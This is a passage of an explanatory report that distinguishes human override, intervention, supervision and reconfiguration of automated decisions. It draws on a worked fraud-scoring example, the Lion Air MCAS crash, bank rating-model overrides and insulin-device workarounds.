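# Human override, intervention and supervision of AI decisions, and the architectures that allow them

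## What are override, intervention and supervision?

Software now makes or prepares many decisions that people used to make alone, such as which benefit claims to investigate, when a truck should brake and what a warehouse should reorder. In many of these systems, a person keeps some power to change what happens. People who write about automation often use "override", "intervention" and "supervision" interchangeably for that power, but the words cover different acts. A person might reject an automated decision, correct the data it came from, or watch the system without changing anything, which may still be necessary.

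The differences matter in practice because the law now requires these powers by name. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a review of AI safety research with a companion report on managing AI agents, quotes two powers from the article. One is to "intervene in the operation" of the system or interrupt it with a stop button. The other is to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and a system with a stop button may still give people no way to reverse a single bad result.

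### The decision pipeline

The decision pipeline is the whole chain from data, through intermediate steps, to a result and the action that a person or machine takes on it. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave an influential breakdown of this chain into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out.

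The breakdown is useful because designers can automate each function to a different degree. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) shows this with weapons, using a somewhat different set of functions (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility). The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets by itself with motion detectors, but its trigger is not autonomous. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, but people choose the target. Calling either weapon "autonomous" leaves out which functions people still perform.

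Parasuraman and colleagues also took up a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and William Verplank had published in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers the person a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 the computer acts first. It always tells the person afterward at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

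Critics have found two different faults in the scale. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change of kind, not degree. At level 5 the person is "in the loop", and nothing takes effect without them. At level 6 the person is "on the loop", and the result takes effect unless they act. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to using a single line, on which more automation always means less human control. Surgical robots are highly automated, yet they let surgeons make more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach. Shneiderman therefore puts automation and human control on separate axes. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because they must act before anyone could step in. Shneiderman also reports that Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken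 the levels more seriously than expected.

For the present subject the scale has a further limit, which a small case brings out.

### A benefits office

Consider a benefits office, invented for the purpose, that scores every file for risk of fraud. The score is

s = 0.4m + 0.6u

where m measures how many required reports the applicant has missed and u measures how much of the money paid into the applicant's account has no explanation. Both run from 0 to 1. The office flags a file if s is at least 0.5. One applicant has m = 0.2 and u = 0.8, so s = 0.08 + 0.48 = 0.56, and the system flags the file. The caseworker, however, knows that the deposit behind the high u was a tax refund. Nobody gave the system that fact. It is private information: something relevant that the person knows and the system does not have.

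The system performs all four functions. It collects the reporting record and the bank deposits, calculates m, u and s from them, compares s with 0.5, and passes flagged files on, for example to an investigator.

The caseworker can override the system by removing the flag. The file then goes back to the ordinary pile, but u stays at 0.8 and s at 0.56 in the records. She can instead intervene by recording the deposit as a refund, which lowers u, and the system recalculates s. With m at 0.2, any u below 0.7 brings the score under the line, so whether the flag is removed depends on how much of u the deposit accounted for. She or a manager can also supervise, watching as the system flags files and sends them on by itself, and acting if she or the manager notices a problem with this one. If the person supervising misses the problem, the investigator gets the file.

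Now suppose that a flag takes effect only once the caseworker confirms it. This is level 5, whether she can only accept or reject the flag or can also correct the deposit. The scale ranks how much of the deciding the computer does, not which part of the pipeline the person can reach. Rating the four functions separately, as Parasuraman and colleagues proposed, helps somewhat, because a caseworker who can correct u takes part in acquiring or analysing information, while one who can only reject the flag does not.

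The office is invented, but similar situations exist. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives social fraud detection as an example of an AI-assisted process that can have automatic consequences for people before any official can step in.

### The terms

In an override, a person replaces or rejects the system's result without changing what produced it. In an intervention, a person changes the data, settings or intermediate steps behind a result, and the system computes the result again.

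When a case is unclear, it helps to ask whether the system ran again with something changed. If the caseworker raises the threshold to 0.6 for this one file, a score of 0.56 no longer reaches it and the flag disappears, just as if she had removed it by hand. This is still an intervention, because she changed a setting and the system made the comparison again.

Supervision is a continuing job, whereas an override or an intervention is a single act. A supervisor monitors a system that runs by itself, and can override it, intervene in it or stop it. The idea comes from engineering, where Sheridan used "supervisory control" to describe operators programming a computer from time to time and continuing to receive information from it while the computer handles the moment-to-moment control. Writers on AI more often say "oversight". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines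 human oversight as a deliberate activity, meant to reduce risk, in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when their judgment, fixed criteria or the law call for it. It is deliberate in the sense that an organisation must assign people to the role and train them for it. A trained overseer is therefore supervising even on a day when they find nothing to correct, while a caseworker who happens to spot one wrong flag is not a supervisor, because that role requires assignment and training.

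Override, intervention and supervision all depend on what the system lets a person see and do. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, requires a controllable system to be able to present its state to the person or other outside agent in control, and to accept and carry out that controller's instructions. The specification calls the parts of the interface where someone can apply a control "control points". If the caseworker's screen has a button for removing flags but no field for correcting deposits, she can override but not intervene, however well she understands the case. If the screen shows only the word "flagged" and not the deposits, she may never learn that there is anything to correct.

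A supervisor can also stop a system, which is neither an override nor an intervention. Shutting down the scoring program doesn't replace its result or correct its data. It prevents new flags, but the applicant's file stays flagged until someone deals with it. Stopping an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as browsers, files and code, can leave much worse problems than one flag, because the agent may already have sent messages or deleted files. The Singapore AI Safety Institute therefore asks for "interruptibility", which means that people should be able to pause, redirect and stop an agent and reverse its actions, and that the agent should be unable to tamper with these controls.

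A pause differs from a full stop in that the system resumes without anyone having to remember to switch it back on. Some trucks have a brake assistant meant to prevent rear-end collisions, which may brake against the driver's wishes when a car joins the highway close in front. Herrmann recounts that some drivers therefore switch the assistant off at such places and occasionally forget to switch it on again. Herrmann's remedy is a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it switches itself back on and signals that it has done so.

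In a takeover, a person temporarily performs the task in the system's place. Herrmann describes a driver whose car is parking itself and is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, so the driver takes the controls and parks the car herself. A takeover is best understood as an override that lasts, because each movement of the wheel replaces one that the system would have made, and the parking program stays the same. Gaube and colleagues use "handover" for cases where people take over because the system has failed or reached the limit of its competence. The ISO/IEC technical specification distinguishes getting control from using it. A transfer of control changes who holds the control points, even if the new holder has not yet used them.

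Reconfiguration, finally, is a lasting change to the system itself. Herrmann explains the difference with an office coffee machine that has a knob for adding water. Turning the knob is an intervention if it affects only one cup, and a reconfiguration if it changes every cup from then on, which the next person may not expect. In the benefits office, lowering the weight of u for all future files would be a reconfiguration, because it would change the scores of applicants the caseworker has never heard of.

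### How usage varies

Other writers define these terms differently. "Intervention" is used at least as loosely as "human in the loop", which Baum and Laux complain covers both an annotator who supplies labels that a learning system requests and a manager who could in theory override an automated hiring recommendation.

Herrmann defines an intervention as a change that lasts for a limited time or applies to a limited set of cases, which excludes permanent changes. He also excludes emergency stops, because an intervention always leaves the system ready to resume. He sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take. Rejecting a result for the time being is level 1, rejecting or modifying the decision in the current case is level 2, and changing the data, thresholds or rules starts at level 3. His levels separate the acts that the terms above distinguish, but he calls them all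 interventions.

According to Baum and Laux, if a process would produce its result without a person, that person intervenes by preventing, modifying or overriding the result, or by altering the process itself. Retraining the system after a weekly review is therefore an intervention. Gaube and colleagues start from the purpose of reducing risk. They count correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning the system as interventions.

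Applied to a benefits office whose system runs by itself under a supervisor's eye, the usages compare as follows.

| Act | Term used from here on | Herrmann | Baum and Laux | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the flag from one file | override | intervention | intervention | intervention |
| Correcting u in one file, so that the system scores it again | intervention | intervention | intervention | intervention |
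| Shutting the scoring program down | stopping | emergency stop | intervention | intervention |
| Lowering the weight of u for all future files | reconfiguration | reconfiguration | intervention | intervention |

The wide use of "intervention" is convenient for someone drafting a rule or assigning responsibility for a system, who mainly wants to be sure that a person can do something when things go wrong. But when the word covers every corrective act, readers can't tell from it what the person corrected. Two offices could both report that their staff "intervened" in a hundred cases, even if one office's staff had removed a hundred flags and the other's had repaired a hundred records. Article 14 gives the narrower use limited support. It names overriding separately, but it mentions "intervene" alongside the stop button and the passage does not mention correcting data.

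From here on, this report uses the three terms in their narrow senses. Override means changing or rejecting a system's result. Intervention means changing what produced the result so that the system computes it again. Supervision means watching a running system with the power to override it, intervene in it or stop it. When a researcher uses "intervention" for simply rejecting a result, this report still counts it as an override.

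## How does changing the result differ from changing what lies behind it?

Two equations describe the decision pipeline in its simplest form:

z = g(x)

y = f(z)

Here x is the data, z is the intermediate values the system calculates from it, and y is the result. In the benefits office, x is the reporting record and the list of bank deposits, and z is the pair of numbers m and u. The function f calculates s = 0.4m + 0.6u and compares it with the threshold of 0.5, and y is either a flag or no flag.

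An override sets the result, y, and leaves the rest alone. An intervention changes x, z or a setting inside f, such as the threshold, and the system then runs again from that point. The person intervening therefore doesn't choose the result, which may be the same as before.

### One wrong number, two rules

The difference matters when something besides the flag depends on z. Suppose the benefits office has a second rule that holds an applicant's payments whenever u is at least 0.7. The applicant with the tax refund has m = 0.2 and u = 0.8, which gives s = 0.56, so the system flags the file and holds the payments.

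If the caseworker overrides the flag, no investigator will call, but u is still 0.8 and the applicant still gets no money. If she records the deposit as a refund and u drops to 0.1, the score becomes s = 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14, and the flag and the hold both disappear. If she raises the threshold to 0.6 for this file, the flag disappears but the hold stays, since the second rule doesn't use that threshold.

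| What the caseworker does | u | s | Threshold | Flag | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.5 | yes | on hold |
| Removes the flag | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.5 | no | on hold |
| Records the deposit as a refund | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.5 | no | go out |
| Raises the threshold for this file | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.6 | no | on hold |

She can override the hold too, if she knows about it. But she needs a separate override for every rule that uses u, including any that another department adds next year, whereas one correction to u covers them all.

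The pilots of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, kept overriding a result without changing its cause. An automated system called MCAS pushed the nose of their Boeing 737 Max down because it relied on a single sensor that misread the angle between the nose and the oncoming air, as the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported from the official investigation. The captain's sensor read more than 20 degrees higher than the copilot's, according to Fortune (2018). There were 24 nose-down movements, which the crew countered by trimming the nose up again, according to a presentation published by SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research institute. Trimming did not change the sensor reading, so the system pushed the nose down again.

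The investigators also blamed the crash on poor training and maintenance, and they found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction of this system. But the designers of MCAS had relied on pilots to override it. The presentation lists among their assumptions that a crew would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counteract it without a specific procedure.

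### When the data are right and the result is wrong

Changing the result is sometimes better than correcting the data. A second applicant at the benefits office has m = 0.9 and u = 0.3, so s = 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54, and the system flags his file. The caseworker knows that he missed nearly all his reports because he was in hospital, but the model has no field for the reason.

The file is accurate, and he did miss the reports. To clear the flag through the data, the caseworker would have to bring m below 0.8 by recording reports that nobody filed. That would mislead anyone else who uses the record, such as a manager who wants to know how many applicants fail to report, so the caseworker should override the flag instead.

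She could also raise the threshold to 0.6 for this one file and leave the record unchanged. But her only reason for choosing 0.6 would be that it is above 0.54. The threshold represents how much risk the office will tolerate, and a hospital stay doesn't change that. She would be overriding the flag indirectly, and a colleague who later found the odd threshold would struggle to work out why it was there.

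If a recorded value is false, the caseworker should correct it. If every recorded value is true but the model leaves out something that matters, she should override the result, at least until someone adds a field for the missing fact.

Bank regulation makes a similar distinction. Many banks use their own models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default (probability of default, or PD) and how much the bank would then lose (loss given default, or LGD). The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017) allow staff to use judgement in rating qualitative factors and in overriding the model's inputs or outputs. (An "override of inputs" is an intervention in the sense used here.) When a bank receives new information about a factor in the model, it must promptly include it in the rating. If a loan has been in default so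 long that the bank is no longer allowed to estimate any future recoveries, staff may override the output to account for existing collateral. Like the hospital stay, the collateral is relevant, but the ordinary calculation leaves it out.

People can override a system's result without distrusting the system. In *Qualitative assessment of user experiences of a novel smart phone application*, a small study of people with type 1 diabetes who used an app to calculate their insulin doses, four participants said they had overridden the app's dose for specific reasons, such as exercise or snacking, without doubting the app.

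### Changing the data to get the result

When a system offers no way to override it, people sometimes falsify the data instead. Automated insulin delivery systems measure a person's glucose and adjust the supply of insulin. In *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes Care*, Nefs (2022) describes users who enter "fake carbohydrates", food they have not eaten, so that the device delivers extra insulin. Nefs suspects that such tricks are more common than doctors realise, because many users hesitate to mention them.

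*The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a 2025 position statement by Italian diabetes specialists, goes further and describes entering fake carbohydrates as a technique. One device reduces the insulin dose at meals whenever it predicts low blood sugar, and users cannot switch this function off. The statement therefore describes entering 10 to 70 percent more carbohydrates than the patient plans to eat. For another device, it recommends manual correction doses at most every two to three hours and warns against relying on fake carbohydrates.

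The false entry changes the result, but it also stays in the system. One woman interviewed for *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, a study of women who use an open-source system, said that after her fake entries the software still counts carbohydrates that aren't there, and then "reacts a little more aggressively". She wanted that effect, but someone who had forgotten the entry, or a doctor reading the log, could easily misunderstand what the device was doing.

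Loan officers have done something similar for worse reasons. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied almost 250,000 retail loan applications at a bank that calculated its ratings from hard information only, which should have left the officers no room for discretion. Officers whose pay depended on loan volume manipulated the ratings anyway. The practice was widespread, and low performers did more of it toward the end of the year. It cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. In an earlier version of the study, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) show how officers reran the scoring with changed entries until a loan passed the cut-off. Loans with more trials also defaulted more often, which one would not expect if the extra trials had mostly corrected typing errors.

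In the notation above, such an officer starts with the result she wants, y*, and looks for data x′ such that f(g(x′)) = y*. A log of her actions would look just like a log of interventions, since she changed the data and the model ran again, but she has in effect overridden the model and hidden the override. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the person would make the same change if it didn't affect the result. The caseworker would still record the payment as a tax refund, because it was one, while the loan officer would leave the data alone.

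### What each act requires and what it leaves behind

The worked cases show that a correction affects every later step that uses the corrected value, while an override affects only the result and whatever follows from it. A correction is therefore more powerful when it is true and more dangerous when it is false, as with the fake carbohydrates.

The equation y = f(z) also still holds after an intervention, with new numbers in it, but not after an override. The overridden file shows a score of 0.56, a threshold of 0.5 and no flag, so anyone who recalculates it will get the flag back. Overrides also make it easier to treat like cases differently, because two applicants with the same m and u can get different results from different caseworkers. Interventions that change only data give the same result for the same numbers, but this no longer holds if the threshold is raised for one file.

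It is harder to say which act requires more knowledge. To correct the deposit, the caseworker needs to know only that the money was a tax refund. To override the flag responsibly, she needs to understand the whole case, because she is deciding whether anyone should investigate the applicant. However, she can override the flag without knowing how the score was produced, while a correction requires her to know which number was wrong. Herrmann illustrates this with the self-parking car that is about to roll onto the soil around a tree. The driver can take the wheel without knowing what went wrong, but Herrmann thinks she should also know whether the car lacks the sensors to detect such soil, has misread its sensor data, or has a dirty camera. Experiments are needed to show which act people perform better.

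Someone reviewing decisions later can see from a correction what the person thought was wrong, but from a bare override only that somebody disagreed. The EBA therefore requires banks to record the size of each override, the reason, the date, and who performed and approved it, if possible with a reason from a fixed list. Banks must also set a maximum rate of overrides for each model. They may let staff raise a risk estimate without limit, but they must limit how far staff can lower one, whether through the inputs or the output. An officer paid by loan volume would want to lower the estimate.

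An override leaves the model's result in the file next to the person's, so a bank can later check which came closer to what happened. The guidelines require banks to make this comparison and to act if overrides have made the ratings much less accurate. After an intervention, the original result is lost unless someone saved it.

The final difference is how long the effect lasts. An override usually covers one result, so when the office runs its scores again next month, u is still 0.8 and the flag returns. Hospitals have the same problem with drug-allergy alerts, which appear when a doctor prescribes something listed as an allergy in the patient's record. According to *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, studies of hospital prescribing repeatedly find that doctors override more than 90 percent of these alerts and consider most of those overrides appropriate.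 But overriding an alert leaves the allergy in the record, so the next prescription can trigger the alert again. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a study from January 2026, warns that overriding then becomes a habit and doctors miss the alerts that matter.

The alternative is to change the record, for example by downgrading a penicillin allergy when the patient has taken amoxicillin, a related drug, without trouble. Some researchers would let software propose such changes. The review treats whether software may write to the allergy field as a question of governance as much as technology. That seems right, because a wrong change would suppress a true alert for everyone who treats the patient.

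A correction to an input can still apply after the model is replaced. When a bank asked what should happen to old overrides after it replaces a rating model, the EBA answered that corrected inputs still count if the new model uses the same factor. Old overrides of outputs may no longer be appropriate, for instance because the new model has different rating grades. If they aren't, the bank has to adjust its estimates and add a safety margin for the uncertainty.

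### Six levels of effort

Herrmann's six levels rank interventions by mental effort. They apply both to continuous control, as in vehicles and smart homes, and to decisions about single cases, as in fraud detection or warehouse orders.

| Level | Continuous control | Decisions about cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupt the system for a while. *Pause a self-parking car until a group of children has passed.* | Reject a result for now. *Delay an automatic order until a storm has passed.* |
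| 2 | Take over detailed control. *Drive by hand past a construction site.* | Reject or change the decision in this case. *Change the quantity of an automatic order.* |
| 3 | Change data, thresholds or rules for the process under way. *Reduce the car's speed through a scenic landscape.* | Change data, thresholds or rules for this case. *Enter a rule that takes certain goods off priority delivery.* |
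| 4 | Change parameters or rules to see what happens. *Raise an alarm threshold in a heating system and watch whether the alarm was needed.* | Do the same with a case. *Make a route planner avoid one route to see whether rush-hour transport gets faster.* |
| 5 | Change what the system will do in a future period. *Reduce automatic watering for some days.* | Change how it will treat certain future cases. *Delay some types of order until a supplier has updated its warranties.* |
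| 6 | Influence several processes and allow for side effects. *Postpone several energy-hungry processes in a smart home until the sun is back.* | Influence several cases that depend on each other. *Hold one order until a court has ruled, although other deliveries depend on it.* |

Herrmann uses "effort" mainly to mean planning. At level 1, a person only has to decide when the system should resume. At level 3, they have to anticipate what a changed threshold will do, and at level 4 they have to watch the effects and adapt. At level 6, a change in one place may cause problems elsewhere.

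One of his examples covers several levels. A system warns a plant operator that a pump needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates too much. She can ignore the warning and wait, with a spare pump at hand (level 1). She can raise the threshold for tolerable fluctuations (level 3). Or she can go back to old cases in which the system correctly predicted a failure and check whether it would still have done so with the higher threshold (level 4). The benefits office should run a similar check before it makes a habit of raising the threshold to 0.6, by finding out how many proven frauds scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

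Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and carry out actions, and did not test them. Some of his examples fit awkwardly. He lists entering emergency requirements into a warehouse system under level 2, although changing data belongs at level 3 by his definition. He places telling a car to "slow down" at level 2, but reducing its speed for the scenery at level 3. The order of the levels is also open to doubt. Recording a deposit as a tax refund is level 3, yet it may take a caseworker much less thought than deciding at level 2 whether to let a suspicious file go. Anticipating the effects of a change is hard work only for someone aiming at a particular effect, and a caseworker who just wants the record to be right doesn't need to do it.

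### Pausing, stopping, working around and reconfiguring

Herrmann limits every intervention to a certain time or to certain cases. This limit goes back to *Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017), which defines an intervention as a user's action that diverts a running automated system from its predefined behaviour. The paper's simplest example is a lamp with a motion sensor. Its owner configures it once by setting how sensitive it is and how long it stays on. She intervenes when she keeps it on longer one evening.

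They describe the change in terms of the "granularity of control", meaning how many actions a person needs to get what she wants. A driver who parks by hand checks and corrects the car's movement every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With a parking assistant, she only chooses a space and starts the procedure. Intervening means returning temporarily to finer control, and the difficulty is often in how the intervention ends. If the passenger of a self-driving car presses the accelerator and then lets go, she may want the car to slow down or to choose its own speed again. The designer has to decide how the car will respond, and the passenger has to know what it will do.

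An emergency stop has no such return built in. Herrmann points out that restarting the system can be slow and awkward, so people let a faulty process run on. Or they use a workaround, a way of getting the task done that nobody planned and that the rules may forbid. A workaround usually changes the procedures around a system rather than the system itself, as when a caseworker keeps a flagged file in her drawer. (Nefs also counts fake carbohydrates as workarounds, although they change what the device calculates.) An intervention gives people a legitimate option between shutting the system down and putting up with it.

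He proposed a button that suspends the brake assistant for a set time, because some truck drivers switch it off and forget to switch it on again. Under similar new UN rules, drivers can switch the assistant off for only 15 minutes before it comes back on by itself, according to the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation (ETSC 2022). The German Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport says the rules apply to new vehicle types from September 2025 and to all new vehicles from September 2028.

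The evidence is less clear on why drivers switch the assistant off. Herrmann mentions unwanted braking when a car joins the highway close in front. However, the ministry describes test drives in which Germany's highway research institute found no false warnings or false braking on motorways, apart from a few cases at construction sites. The safety council says drivers apparently want to follow the vehicle ahead more closely. Braking can be unwelcome without being false, so both explanations may be true. The 15-minute limit solves the problem of drivers forgetting to switch the assistant back on, but a driver who wants to tailgate can still do so during that time, which is what the assistant is there to prevent.

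Repeated interventions are a sign that the system needs a lasting change. If drivers press the button at every highway entrance, Herrmann suggests that engineers use location data to suspend the assistant there automatically, with a clear warning in the cab. A car needs reconfiguring if it parks near unprotected soil every day outside its owner's home, but not if it does so only occasionally. If a fraud system wrongly suspects almost everyone with dual citizenship, caseworkers shouldn't have to correct the files one by one. Herrmann leaves the final decision on reconfiguring to people and asks that everyone who uses the system learn of the change. The banking guidelines likewise require a bank to improve a model that has many overrides.

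### What an interface has to offer

What the caseworker would need on her screen illustrates most of Herrmann's requirements for an intervention interface. She needs to see the deposits behind u and, preferably, what the score would become if she changed one. She needs controls she can reach quickly and a way to undo her changes. The screen should show when a temporary change begins and ends, both to her and to colleagues who may open the same file. She should be able to restore the old threshold without having to remember it. The system should record what she changed and let her add a comment on why.

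Two further requirements concern the choice between changing the result and changing the data. The interface should offer as many of the six levels as suit the task, so that people can override a result or correct the data, whichever they need to do. It should also let people address sensing, deciding and acting separately. In the parking example, the driver could change the data by standing between the tree and the car, so that the sensors detect an obstacle. She could change a threshold by telling the car to turn at a greater distance from obstacles this time. Or she could replace the result by taking over only the changes of direction, pressing a button for each. Concept bottleneck models apply the same idea to machine learning by making z consist of features that people can name.

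Some of these demands conflict. Schmidt and Herrmann want interfaces to take up as little attention as possible, because automation is meant to run without being watched, but they also want people to notice when they could step in. They call this the feedback dilemma and recommend unobtrusive displays, along with previews that let users try out an intervention safely. It is unknown whether that is enough. Herrmann concedes that no empirical study has derived such requirements and that nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface. He adds that laboratory tests are difficult, because interventions respond to exceptional problems that researchers can't easily anticipate or reproduce.

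### Does it depend on where one cuts the pipeline?

A sceptic could object that the distinction depends only on where one draws the line between "result" and "what lies behind it". Suppose a separate program produces u by reading the description of each deposit and determining whether the deposit has an explanation. If the caseworker types 0.1 over the 0.8, she intervenes in the scoring, but she also overrides the deposit program's result. Similarly, if another program plans the investigators' visits from the list of flags, she both overrides the scoring and intervenes in the planning when she removes a flag.

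The objection is correct about the names. In any chain of steps, setting a value overrides the step that produced it and intervenes in every later step that uses it. The words have a definite meaning only once the system and the result are specified. EU banking law specifies the process. In the passage that the EBA page quotes, human judgement may "override the inputs or outputs of the assignment process", which sorts borrowers into grades. For the benefits office, the flag is a sensible choice of result, because that is where the system's work begins to affect the applicant. Herrmann's levels avoid the problem by ranking effort instead of location, but the problem returns with his demand for separate access to sensing, deciding and acting.

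Removing the flag leaves the payments on hold, and lowering u to 0.1 releases them, wherever one cuts the pipeline and whatever one calls each change. Where a change is made also affects how long it lasts, even if both changes being compared count as interventions. If the caseworker types 0.1 over u but doesn't mark the deposit as a refund, the program will calculate u from the same deposits next month and get 0.8 again. If she marks the deposit, the correction will last. A log entry that reads "u changed from 0.8 to 0.1, deposit not relabelled" would let a colleague predict that the flag and the hold will return.

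## What does a supervisor do that a participant in the decision does not?

Suppose the caseworker at the benefits office is ill for a day and the system flags 30 files. If a flag takes effect only once she confirms it, the 30 files wait until she comes back. If flags go to the investigators at five o'clock unless she removes them first, all 30 go out. She may have the same screen, training and power to reject a flag in both cases, but the cases differ in what happens when she does nothing.

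Baum and Laux base their account of human involvement on the difference between participants and supervisors. They call a participant, or person in the loop, a "gate" and a supervisor, or person on the loop, a "switch", who can redirect a process that runs even if they do nothing.

### Approval and veto

If a caseworker is attentive, an approval requirement and a veto window would often give the same results. If she is absent, overloaded or distracted, an approval requirement delays decisions, while a veto window leaves mistakes uncorrected. Which is safer depends on whether the decision can wait. A fraud flag can usually wait a day, but a car that had to wait for permission to brake in an emergency would crash.

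An approval requirement ensures that a person acts, but not that she thinks first. If the caseworker confirms all 30 flags without opening the files, every decision requires her approval, but she checks none of them. Baum and Laux therefore hold that a well-prepared person with a switch may protect people better than someone whose approval is required but who approves everything.

It is less obvious what a supervisor contributes when she watches and decides not to act. If the result needs her sign-off, giving it is an action, even if it is routine. If it doesn't, the result would have been the same without her. Baum and Laux argue that her watching still matters because she would have caught a defective result, but this makes her contribution depend entirely on what she would have done. A supervisor who watched 30 correct flags go out leaves the same record as one who slept through them,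 which is one reason it is hard to test whether supervision works.

A rival classification is based on how much of the result a person can shape. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) treat the person as something a program can consult during a computation. They count only consultations that could lead to more than one output, and stopping the program doesn't count as an output. In their route planner example, a driver who can only take or refuse a single suggested route is doing "trivial monitoring". If she picks from several routes, she performs an "endpoint action". If the planner repeatedly prompts her for input and works with her answers, she is in an "involved interaction".

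The two classifications can give different results for the same driver. The single suggested route has no effect until she accepts it, so Baum and Laux would call her a gate, while Chiodo and colleagues put her in their weakest category. Conversely, the process can run without a supervisor who can correct u in any file, but she has a great deal of influence when she intervenes. A system's designer has to decide both whether it should wait for a person and how much that person can change.

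### During operation, afterwards and in advance

A supervisor can act at different times, which Baum and Laux illustrate with a self-driving car. The car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so for lane changes she is a gate rather than a supervisor. It chooses its own route around traffic, but she can overrule that route while it drives, which makes her a supervisor during operation. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to correct, but she may be able to set the brakes' sensitivity or trigger distance, perhaps within a range fixed by law. Baum and Laux count setting these limits in advance as supervision too.

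A supervisor can also review the system's decisions later, by reading the logs every day or auditing it every week, and then adjust the system. A fleet manager, for example, might go through last month's braking records and then have the trigger distance changed.

Supervision during operation differs from later review because the person can still act before the result takes effect, however long that takes. If the benefits office holds its flags until Friday so that a manager can remove the bad ones, the manager is supervising during operation, though slowly. If the flags go out at once and the manager reads the log on Friday, the investigators may already have called on the wrong people, and the manager can only change what the system does next week.

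Once the system has made a wrong decision in the applicant's case, only supervision during operation can stop it. Later review and limits set in advance change the decision process, and because those changes usually last, most of them are reconfigurations.

Baum and Laux count setting limits in advance as supervision, rather than design, only when someone sets the limits for a particular deployment and can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. They think this kind of supervision may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to follow each step. They seem right about speed, but supervisors are there partly to handle unforeseen cases, which limits set in advance don't cover.

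### What the job consists of

As engineers first described it, supervision involves more than watching and stepping in. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) lists six tasks for the supervisor: planning, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring how it carries out the instructions, discovering when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. In *Automation*, Sheridan makes diagnosing the problem a separate task, which is sensible because a person may notice that something is wrong long before she knows what it is.

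In Sheridan's scheme, the supervisor may deal with one computer that passes her instructions on to other computers near the machinery. This arrangement helps when signals take a long time to arrive or when one station coordinates many machines.

At the benefits office, planning would mean deciding what kinds of fraud to look for and how many false suspicions to tolerate. Teaching would mean choosing the weights and the threshold. While monitoring, the supervisor might discover that u rises every spring, when tax refunds arrive. She could then correct the affected files or suspend the scoring, and learn to set up the system differently next year. (Sheridan's "intervening" is a wide term, which includes taking over by hand and reprogramming.)

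A caseworker who only confirms flags does none of the planning or teaching. An official whose job is to watch a system that other people bought and configured may do none of it either. She then has to recognise when the system is behaving wrongly without having helped decide how it should behave.

A supervisor can oversee more systems than someone who takes part in each decision. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a study with experienced drone operators, found that one operator could efficiently supervise the health and status of up to 15 aircraft but could control the missions and payloads of no more than three.

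### One person in both roles

Many organisations make one person both participant and supervisor. In Baum and Laux's example, the driver participates in choosing the destination, because the car can't set or change it without her, and she also supervises the automated driving. They see no contradiction between the two roles, but they do see a conflict, since someone who holds both is part of the process she is supposed to judge from outside.

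A caseworker who confirms flags all day knows the files, unlike an auditor from another department, so she is well placed to notice that the system wrongly suspects people with two bank accounts. But reporting the error would mean admitting that she confirmed many of the mistaken flags herself, and it would delay files she has to finish. She may also have grown used to trusting the score (automation bias).

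Baum and Laux suggest two remedies. One is to divide oversight into layers, so that if the person handling individual decisions can't be independent, someone else looks for patterns across many decisions, and another person or department checks that the organisation follows the rules. The other is to design the system to counteract the participant's biases, for example by showing her where her judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

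Neither the layers nor the benchmark removes the conflict, as they acknowledge, and they have not tested either. Their own account of timing implies a weakness in the layers, because an independent reviewer who looks for patterns afterwards comes too late to help an applicant whose file has already gone out. The benchmark can help with the current file, but only if someone can produce a second opinion that doesn't share the first system's errors.

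Separating the supervisor's role from the participant's doesn't guarantee that the supervisor judges independently. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees a system that warns of danger to intensive care patients. The system issues warnings without her, and her only role is to let them stand or override them. Over time, though, she learns to see risk the way the system presents it, and this shapes her judgment even when she overrides a warning. If the system overlooks some type of patient, she may come to overlook them too.

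### Why watching can be harder than doing

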